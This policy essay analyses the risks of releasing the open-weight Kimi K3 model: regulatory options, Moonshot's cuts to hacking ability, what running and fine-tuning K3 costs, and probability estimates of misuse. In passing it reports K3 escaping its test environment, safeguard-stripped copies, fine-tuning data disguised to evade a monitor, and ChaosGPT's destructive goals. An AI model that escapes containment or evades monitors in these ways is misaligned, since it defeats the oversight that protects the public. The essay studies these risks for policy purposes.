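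Some critics had accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, saying it wanted the government to protect its business with a ban. A ban on business use would fit that charge best because it would remove cheaper rivals to Anthropic's models, which is partly why Amodei rejected it. But the measures he supports would also help Anthropic. Chip controls slow its Chinese competitors, rules on distillation make its models harder to imitate, and a large company can afford compulsory tests more easily than a small one. He would reduce that last advantage by exempting less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities.

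The signatories have interests of their own. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and several cloud companies on the list rent out machines to run them. Nearly everyone in the dispute can be suspected of self-interest, so that suspicion is a poor guide to who is right.

Amodei's proposal does not say what a model would have to do to pass. If testers examined only the released version, a model might pass by refusing dangerous requests, even if those refusals were easy to remove. If testers retrained each model as an attacker would, and failed any that then gave dangerous help, the rule might keep most frontier-level weights private without banning their release. Amodei wrote that testing should settle whether open models pose more risk, and pointed to new training methods that might make them safer.

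Others took similar positions between a ban and no rules. An article in Tech Policy Press calls banning open models "a terrible idea" but argues that they should not be exempt from rules on reducing risk. Another, in Just Security, suggests that the United States require every model, including Chinese ones, to pass a safety assessment before entering its market. Companies that want American customers would then have a reason to test early, though others could still publish their weights. Amodei accepted that testing would work only if it were global and China took part. He thought China might agree to limited cooperation against biological weapons, which threaten it as well.

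### What governments can still do after publication

The Commerce Department's order of June 2026 took Anthropic's hosted models offline within hours because Anthropic controlled the servers. No company has that control over K3. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still help after publication, but only at the right chokepoints, where a government can control something that users of the weights need. The weights are no longer a chokepoint, but the machines that run them may be.

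| Measure | Whom it can still affect | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Make companies that host the model screen and monitor customers | People who rent access to K3 | People with enough hardware of their own, and customers of hosts abroad |
| Restrict chip sales | Buyers of new machines, and the developer's next model | Owners of existing machines |
| Forbid businesses to use the model | Companies that obey the law | Criminals, foreign companies and hostile states |
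| Put the developer on the Entity List | The developer, when it needs American technology | Everyone who already has the weights |

Of these, rules for hosting companies would probably cover the most misuse of K3 itself. Moonshot recommends running the model on systems with 64 or more AI chips, so most users will rent access from a company that has them. That company can keep records, block obvious attacks and close accounts, much as the developer of a closed model can. Truth on the Market also favours acting through the firms that provide access to models. Agarwal's audit suggests that hosts would need a rule or strong customer pressure to adopt such safeguards, since the second host in that comparison supplied K3 without a filter.

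The advantage could be temporary, because smaller versions and cheaper machines would let more people run K3 without a host. Customers turned away by hosts in one country can also try hosts in another. And hosts can check requests far more easily than they can tell whether a customer's altered copy of K3 has a harmful goal.

Chip controls work more slowly. They might delay Moonshot's next model, which is mainly what Amodei hoped for, but they don't take away the machines people already have. Chinese companies have been short of advanced chips since the United States began restricting access to them in 2022, and Chan thinks the shortage is one reason they find open release attractive. Chinese companies may therefore train fewer powerful models because of chip controls, but be more inclined to publish the ones they have.

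If business use were banned, Moonshot would lose some influence and perhaps some income. The ban would do little to prevent attacks, as Amodei argued, and it would deprive companies like Hugging Face of a tool they have used for defence.

Publication also makes it harder to restrict other models. The American government lifted its June order after less than three weeks. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) attributes the reversal partly to comparable capabilities remaining available elsewhere. Each strong open-weight release adds to those alternatives and so weakens the case for withdrawing a closed model of similar ability.

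### Kimi K3.1 Pro

On 23 October Moonshot launched an upgraded version, Kimi K3.1 Pro. This time it had deliberately limited the model's hacking skills by removing material about cyberattacks from the training text and reinforcement learning tasks, while keeping general programming. The company said it aimed not to release open weights "that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). It planned to publish the weights by 4 November.

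Moonshot also trained a similar version without these cuts, which shows how much difference they made. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the models scored as follows:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But they erased only about a sixth of the improvement since K3, and the released version still solved well over twice as many tasks as K3 had. Three months earlier, K3 had been mediocre at hacking compared with closed models. Its successor was much better even after Moonshot tried to limit this ability, probably because finding and exploiting flaws depends so much on general programming skill. On a separate test of programming agents,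 K3.1 Pro scored 65.7%, just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%.

Without the cuts, K3.1 Pro would have been about five points better at hacking than DeepSeek's model, and with them it was about five points worse. By this measure, Moonshot kept its promise not to raise the level of hacking skill available in open models. But the promise is relative to what others release, so if DeepSeek publishes a model that scores 95%, Moonshot could release one that scores 94% and still keep it. This kind of gradual increase is the "boiling frog" problem that worries critics of marginal-effect reasoning, although Moonshot would not be the company raising the level.

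Moonshot had not followed this rule with K3. In the government tests, K3 beat GLM-5.2, which had been the most capable open-weight model at hacking, so its release in July extended the open frontier. The company either adopted the rule later or did not apply it to K3.

It is hard to tell how voluntary the change was. Moonshot was under pressure from the White House, and K3 had just drawn criticism for escaping its test environment. About a week before the launch of K3.1 Pro, China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting AI tools for finding software flaws. The proposal came too late to have influenced decisions about training data, but Moonshot, which is based in Beijing, may well have expected it.

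Whatever its motives, Moonshot gave up measurable performance on a skill that some customers want. It limited what the model could do but did not hold back from publishing the weights. Its scores also describe only the model as released, and *Deep Ignorance* suggests that someone with good hacking data could restore some of the missing skill by fine-tuning. An attacker could also use DeepSeek's model instead.

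### Whether the release was unilateral

K3 is the only case here in which a company announced the release date in advance and met it, and in which much of its industry publicly supported publishing weights. The release was neither reckless nor stealthy, though "unilateral" can suggest either.

The release still counts as unilateral under the definition used here, because Moonshot made the decision alone and was free to ignore other opinions. The British and American institutes had no power to delay publication. The organisations that signed the industry letter supported open weights in general, but signing it does not show that they had examined K3 or wanted its weights public. People who might be harmed by an attack using K3 had no say in the decision.

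It is much less clear that K3 is an example of the unilateralist's curse. Anthropic and OpenAI had stronger models and kept the weights private, but they also had a commercial reason to, since they sell access to those models. Their decision is therefore weak evidence about whether they thought publishing was harmful. OpenAI and Google even signed the letter. If the developers of leading models had voted on whether to release K3, they might have approved it.

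A vote of governments could have gone differently. The British institute warned that the growing hacking abilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", and American officials were looking for ways to restrict Chinese models. Their objections mixed safety with commercial rivalry and fear of China, so even a clear vote against K3 would not have been based only on harm.

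The Chinese government could have forbidden the release. The day after the launch, its leader, Xi Jinping, told a conference in Shanghai to encourage open source, which some observers took as approval. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Xi also called for stronger risk awareness and for AI to remain secure and controllable. Webster concludes that Beijing wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them. *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (CNAS, 2026) notes that Xi called for laws, monitoring and emergency systems in the same speech.

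Chinese regulators were already talking to large technology companies about tighter export controls, possibly including controls on model weights, according to a Financial Times report discussed on a Sinica Podcast episode about K3. Controls on weights would apply before publication, when a government can still prevent copies from spreading. Moonshot published K3 before any such rule existed. If China adopts one, Chinese companies will need permission for a release like this, but companies elsewhere will still be able to decide alone.

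## How many actors can modify a released frontier-level model

Anyone with a two-terabyte drive and a fast connection can download and store a copy of Kimi K3. Running it takes a machine that few people own, and retraining it takes more hardware and some skill. Only some of the people who can retrain it could make it competently pursue a goal they chose, and very few of them would want a harmful one. The evidence is fairly good on hardware and cost, patchy on who has copies, and thin on competence and intentions.

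### Who holds a copy

Download counts can overstate or understate how many people use a model. Hugging Face has recorded over three million downloads of gpt-oss-120b a month, but the site counts requests for certain small files, such as the configuration file that software reads before loading a model. A program that only checks whether its saved copy is up to date can add to the total. If a company starts a hundred servers every day and each one downloads the model again, it adds about 3,000 downloads a month without anyone new getting the model. The count also leaves out copies that people share by torrent or on a drive, and a hosting company that downloads a model once may serve thousands of customers.

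Popularity is an even weaker guide to how many actors can modify a model. 张 (2026) reports in *月之暗面宣称Kimi K3是“每人可用”的大模型，实则最低入场券200万* that K3 received more than 4,000 likes on Hugging Face in half an hour. Nobody on a home connection could have downloaded the model's 1.56 terabytes in that time.

Counts of derived models are better evidence of skill, because making one requires altering a model. By early 2025 Alibaba counted more than 100,000 models derived from its Qwen family. But many derived models are compressed copies, one person can upload dozens, and most people who alter a Qwen model choose a small one. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* cites analyses that found numerous open-weight models fine-tuned for harmful tasks or to disable safeguards. That doesn't show how many people made them, and anyone with a serious criminal plan has good reason not to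 upload their altered model.

A reasonable guess is that several thousand complete copies of K3 exist, but it is only a guess. The number of holders matters less than it seems, because anyone who can afford to run K3 can easily get a copy.

### What it takes to run K3

K3 contains 896 smaller networks called experts and uses 16 of them for each token. As a result, only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights are active at a time, according to Moonshot AI. This cuts the arithmetic to about 4% of what using every weight would take, but it doesn't cut the memory, because the next token may need different experts. All 1.56 terabytes of weights must be in fast memory for the model to respond quickly. Holding them would take 25 Mac minis with 64 gigabytes each, and the links between the machines would be far too slow for comfortable use.

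Eight of Nvidia's B200 chips have 1,536 gigabytes of memory in total, which is slightly too little, so a user needs sixteen of them or a server with eight B300s, which have more memory. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips, mainly because a big cluster serves many users more efficiently.

In *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账*, 快刀青衣 (2026) puts the price of a 64-chip system at more than 17 million yuan (about $2.4 million). The chips alone would draw nearly 45 kilowatts at full load, far more than a household supply can provide. 张 puts the minimum cost of entry at 2 million yuan (about $280,000).

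Renting is much cheaper for anyone who needs K3 only briefly. Kensink Labs, which fine-tunes models for clients, lists B200 chips at $2.99 to $6 an hour. Sixteen of them would cost $48 to $96 an hour, or a few hundred dollars for five hours and $35,000 to $70,000 for a month. On 28 July, the day after the release, the cloud company Hyperstack had K3 answering questions eleven minutes after starting the software on a rented cluster. Its engineers had already chosen the hardware and settings, but they published instructions that others can follow.

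How closely anyone monitors a model's use depends on where it runs. Kapoor and colleagues distinguish between a user's own machines, general cloud computers and services that specialise in hosting models. A specialised host knows which model each customer is using and can screen requests, while a general cloud company rents out chips and often doesn't know what customers run on them. 张 names six foreign platforms and software projects that supported K3 on its first day, and says Huawei announced support on its own Ascend chips. This gives people who can't buy Nvidia's chips another way to run the model.

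### What it takes to fine-tune K3

Training needs more memory than running because the computer also has to keep track of how each weight is changing. Spheron, a company that rents out chips, gives these estimates for K3:

| Task | Memory at 4 bits per weight | Memory at 16 bits per weight |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model | 1.5 TB | 6.1 TB |
| Train a small adapter | 2.3 TB | 9.1 TB |
| Retrain every weight | 6.1 TB | 24.2 TB |

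Training an adapter, which leaves the original weights unchanged, takes only about 50% more memory than running the model, so sixteen B200s would be enough at four bits per weight.

Spheron's figures for full retraining may be too low. Applied Compute, a company that trained K3, reports storing 14 bytes for each of the model's 2.8 trillion weights, or about 39 terabytes in total: two bytes for the working copy, four for a more precise copy, four for two running averages of past changes, and four for the latest change. Most of this data can sit in ordinary server memory, which is cheaper than memory on the chips. The company's engineers cut the number of chips per training copy by about 40% by moving data between the two as needed, but few organisations have people who can do that.

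Adapters are much easier to train, and they can change a model a great deal. On the day of K3's release, LMSYS (2026) reported training one by reinforcement learning, which raised the model's score on a set of competition mathematics problems from 43.3% to 76.7% in 12 hours. The starting score is surprisingly low for K3, perhaps because the team limited how long it could reason, so the gain may overstate how much new ability the training added. Still, the method worked on K3 immediately. If the run used 64 B200s, it would have cost $2,300 to $4,600 at Kensink's prices, excluding failed attempts and salaries.

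People can also pay a company to run the training. Fireworks AI offered this for Kimi K3 from the first day, and its *Kimi K3 on Fireworks* describes adapters that learned new tasks in a few dozen steps. Thinking Machines, an American AI company, runs a similar service. In December 2025 it dropped its waiting list and let customers fine-tune Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion weights, according to Thinking Machines' *Tinker*. The customer writes a short program and supplies the data, while the company manages the cluster.

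Renting a training service removes most of the engineering work, but it also means a company can once again inspect the data and close the account. The customer might disguise the data, which Anthropic's experiment with a monitor showed is possible. So anyone with some programming skill and a payment card may be able to fine-tune K3, but far fewer people can do it without using a company that could notice.

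The cheapest way to train privately is to use ordinary memory in place of expensive chips. The software project KTransformers reports that two to four RTX 4090 gaming cards can fine-tune a DeepSeek model with 671 billion weights, given enough ordinary memory. K3 is about four times as large. A similar set-up for K3 would probably need more than two terabytes of memory and a long time to train, but it could cost far less than a 64-chip cluster.

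AI systems can increasingly supply the skill too. PostTrainBench tests how well an AI agent can improve a small model by training it. In Moonshot's results, K3 scored 36.6, compared with 41.4 for Claude Fable 5 and 28.4 for GPT-5.5. Training a small model is much easier than training K3, but an amateur no longer has to write all the training code.

### Whether large models mainly serve large organisations

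Tse and colleagues argue that the misuse risk from the largest open-weight models is concentrated among well-resourced actors, because serving and fine-tuning these models takes a lot of computing power and expertise. The hardware figures support this for retraining every weight privately or running thousands of copies for months, but not for training an adapter, which might cost a few thousand dollars.

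Bengio and colleagues expect that many users won't have the skill or incentive to remove safeguards. That offers little protection once someone else has released an altered copy, such as the abliterated K3, because people can download it without fine-tuning anything themselves.

Counting organisations can also understate how many people could modify a model. If 300 companies each have twenty engineers who can use a suitable cluster, 6,000 people might do so without their employer's approval. An employer may notice a cluster that is busy for a month, but a few hours of adapter training could look like ordinary work.

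Small models are much easier to run and retrain.

| | Kimi K3 | A model with about eight billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware to run it | Sixteen B200s or eight B300s | A laptop |
| Rent for hardware that can train an adapter | $48 to $96 an hour | About $1.10 an hour |
| Cost of a short fine-tuning run | Perhaps a few thousand dollars | About a dollar |
| Skill to fine-tune it privately | Experience with large clusters | Ability to follow a tutorial |

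The last cost is based on the price of Thinking Machines' service, which *Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026) lists as $0.44 per million tokens for Qwen3-8B from 17 July 2026. If each of the 6,000 examples of insecure code in Betley and colleagues' experiment had 500 tokens, one pass through them would cost $1.32. The 305 million tokens of biology in *Deep Ignorance* would cost $134. Millions of people could therefore modify a small model, but the result would be far less capable than K3.

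Costs will fall. Between 2019 and early 2026, the price of training a model like GPT-2 fell by a factor of roughly 2.5 a year. The cost of running K3 may fall more slowly, because better software won't reduce the memory its weights need unless users compress them further and accept worse answers. Better software can still make K3 faster. LMSYS raised its output for a single user from about 113 tokens a second to about 423, partly by having a smaller model draft text for K3 to check.

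Developers can also transfer a large model's abilities to smaller models by training them on its answers. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it included versions trained this way, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion weights, and most people who ran R1 at home used one of those. Moonshot AI released K3 only at full size, but other developers can train smaller models on its output. People will probably be able to run a model as capable as K3 on a single desktop before they can run K3 itself on one.

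### Making the model pursue a goal competently

Some people can misuse a model without fine-tuning it. If the released model already accepts harmful instructions, as K3 did in the government hacking tests, a user only has to write down the goal. For some harmful purposes, the count should therefore include people who can run K3 but not retrain it.

Making the model succeed is much harder. Moonshot AI reports that K3 took about two hours to reproduce a set of astrophysics results that would take an experienced researcher one to two weeks. It read more than 20 papers, wrote over 3,000 lines of code and found inconsistencies in published formulas. A model can check its own work as it goes in a task like this, but a model trying to gather money and stay hidden would face banks, security teams and police trying to stop it. K3 completed only one of ten attacks even on a simulated network with no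 defenders.

Training the model for the goal raises a related problem, because reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt, usually over hundreds or thousands of attempts. A computer can instantly mark answers to Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle that Fireworks AI used for one of its demonstrations. A bank balance would also work as a score, though a slow one, but there is no quick way to score progress towards taking over a country. Someone could train the model on easier practice tasks and hope the skill carries over, which is roughly what AI companies do when they train agents.

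None of this establishes how many actors could modify a released frontier-level model. Companies that build AI agents have many of the necessary skills, as do some criminal groups and government agencies. The number of groups able to fine-tune K3 privately could plausibly be a few hundred or a few thousand. Fewer could build an agent that pursued a difficult goal for weeks against opposition, and no one has published a test of how many.

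### Whether anyone would want to

In April 2023 an anonymous person gave an AI agent five goals, including destroying humanity, establishing global dominance and attaining immortality. The agent, ChaosGPT, used Auto-GPT, a program that lets a language model plan and carry out its own next steps. It searched the web for powerful weapons and found information about the Soviet Union's largest nuclear bomb. It also tried unsuccessfully to recruit another AI agent and posted threats on Twitter, but did no known damage.

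ChaosGPT ran on OpenAI's hosted models, so it is not an example of misused weights, and OpenAI could have cut it off. Its creator may well have been joking or trying to make a point. But within weeks of the tools becoming available, somebody was willing to give a model such a goal and let it run.

Other people sincerely think that AI should eventually take humanity's place. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec looked forward to machines that would succeed humans as their descendants. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in a 2023 talk that succession by AI is inevitable and that people should prepare for it instead of resisting. Neither called for violence, and agreeing with them is very different from building an agent to replace humanity. Still, someone who holds this view may have less reason to object to an AI system escaping human control.

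These examples prove that some people have this wish, but not how common it is among people able to retrain a frontier-level model. There is no good survey of that group. Serious believers are harder to find than people joking in public, because they might keep quiet. The number of people also depends on the goal. Many want to steal money or extort companies, which also counts as an unaligned end, but hardly anyone wants to end human civilisation.

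Groups have occasionally had both the resources and the desire to cause mass destruction. In the 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and a leader who preached the apocalypse. It tried to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin, but its attempts caused no known casualties. In 1995 it killed more than a dozen people in Tokyo with the nerve agent sarin. Its failures with biological weapons illustrate how much competence matters, and an AI model that could have corrected its mistakes would have made the cult far more dangerous.

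### How the number of actors changes the risk

Suppose each capable actor has a 0.1% chance (an invented figure) of trying to turn the model toward a seriously unaligned end. By the same formula as for leaks, the chance that at least one of N independent actors tries is 1 − 0.999^N, which is about 2% for 20 actors and 86% for 2,000.

Independence is a strong assumption, because actors may respond to the same war, political movement or online fashion. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a period in which each actor has a 1% chance of trying, and that nobody tries otherwise. The average chance per actor is still 0.1%, but the chance of at least one attempt can't exceed 10%, however many actors there are.

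Most attempts might also fail. If only one in twenty is competent enough to be dangerous, each actor's chance of making a dangerous attempt falls to 0.005%. The results are:

| Assumption | 20 actors | 200 actors | 2,000 actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent decisions, any attempt | 2% | 18% | 86% |
| Shared cause, any attempt | 1.8% | 9% | 10% |
| Independent decisions, competent attempts only | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
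| Shared cause, competent attempts only | 0.1% | 1% | 6% |

Correlation makes a large difference with 2,000 actors but almost none with 20. It doesn't change the expected number of attempts, which is two for 2,000 actors in both of the first two rows. With a shared cause, there are usually no attempts, but in the bad period there are about twenty at once, which might overwhelm defenders who could handle one.

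Low competence is more reassuring, but it is less likely to last. If better tools raised the share of competent attempts from one in twenty to one in four, the chance that at least one of 2,000 independent actors would make a competent attempt would rise from about 10% to 39%, even if nobody became more hostile.

### What one release adds

The tables so far count everyone who could use the model. To judge the release, one has to subtract what those people could have done without it. In a framework that Kapoor and colleagues propose for this, an analyst names a specific threat, estimates the existing risk and the strength of existing defences, and then looks for evidence of the marginal risk, which is the risk that open models add. The analyst also considers how easily people could defend against this added risk, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues applied the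 framework to seven kinds of misuse in February 2024. They found that most earlier studies had not clearly assessed the marginal risk, and expected the answers to change as models and defences improved.

K3 gives limited additional help to a criminal who wants to break into company networks. The criminal could already use GLM-5.2, which did somewhat worse than K3 in the government tests, along with web searches, existing hacking tools and hosted models. These alternatives matter less to someone who wants to release a self-sustaining agent, because GLM-5.2 may not be good enough at long tasks. No published test shows whether K3 can run such an agent, but if it were the first open model that could, it would add nearly all of the risk.

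The marginal effect of a release also depends on how soon someone else would have released an equivalent model. Suppose a release gives 500 actors an ability they would otherwise have lacked, and each has a 0.1% chance per year of misusing it. If an equivalent model would have appeared nine months later anyway, the release creates a 31% chance of at least one extra attempt at misuse. If it would have appeared three months later, the chance is 12%. Both figures assume that actors decide independently.

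Open models of GPT-3's size arrived more than two years after OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020. EleutherAI started work on its larger copy in December 2020 and published GPT-NeoX-20B, which was about a ninth of GPT-3's size, in February 2022. Meta shared a full-sized equivalent with researchers in May 2022, a little before open models of that size arrived. The main obstacles were computing power and engineering skill. If OpenAI had published GPT-3's weights, there would have been no wait. Publishing its training code instead might have saved EleutherAI's mostly part-time contributors a couple of months, but an experienced team at Meta only a couple of weeks.

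By November 2025 the best open models trailed the best closed ones by less than a year, according to the update to the *International AI Safety Report*. Bengio and colleagues gave a similar figure in February 2026, using an index that combines 39 tests. K3's results suggest that the gap has narrowed further, since it equalled or beat GPT-5.5, OpenAI's previous leading model, on most of the tests in Moonshot's comparison. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) warned that early benchmarks might overstate how reliably K3 performs real work. K3 was also much further behind at hacking, so an overall estimate of the lag can be badly wrong for a particular danger. These comparisons also leave out any stronger models that companies haven't released.

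The marginal effect of a release depends on how long the public would otherwise have waited for the next open model. The lag behind closed models instead shows how long the best developers had an ability before the public got the weights, which is time that defenders could have used. For hacking, the wait after K3 was short. By late October, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash was far ahead of K3 on Moonshot's hacking test. If DeepSeek would have released its model anyway, K3 gave attackers a head start of at most about three months.

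But DeepSeek might have moved more slowly without K3. As 张 notes, Moonshot published a technical report and three pieces of its training technology along with the weights, and rivals could learn from them. K3 may also have pressured other companies to release something better. A release that speeds up its own replacement looks less important than it was, because the ability then seems likely to have spread anyway.

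### How copies age

Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro in early November 2026 (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). K3 had been the company's best open model for about a hundred days. Most people who want a capable open model now have little reason to choose K3, and deleting every copy of it would do little to reduce what attackers can do.

Defences can also catch up with an old model. A software company can use a newer model to find and fix the flaws K3 could find before attackers use them. Banks can learn to recognise scams run with K3. But software fixes only help the people who install them. In March 2017 Microsoft released a fix for a Windows flaw, and two months later the WannaCry attack used that flaw to disable computers around the world, including many in British hospitals. An old model could remain useful for years against systems that have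 not been updated.

Released weights become easier to use over time as hardware gets cheaper and both fine-tuning methods and software for running agents improve. If the number of capable actors doubles each year while better defences cut each attempt's chance of success by 30% a year, the expected number of successes grows by 40% a year (2 × 0.7 = 1.4). If defences cut that chance by 60% a year, the expected number falls by 20% a year (2 × 0.4 = 0.8). The danger from a set of weights may therefore peak well after their release, although newer models may account for most of the total danger by then.

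The biological risk from a released model may not fall much as the model ages. A virus's physical properties don't change when better AI models appear, and vaccines are slow to arrive, as Amodei argued. If a model can help a novice make a dangerous pathogen, it will remain as dangerous five years later unless governments have by then made the materials harder to get or prepared to contain an outbreak.
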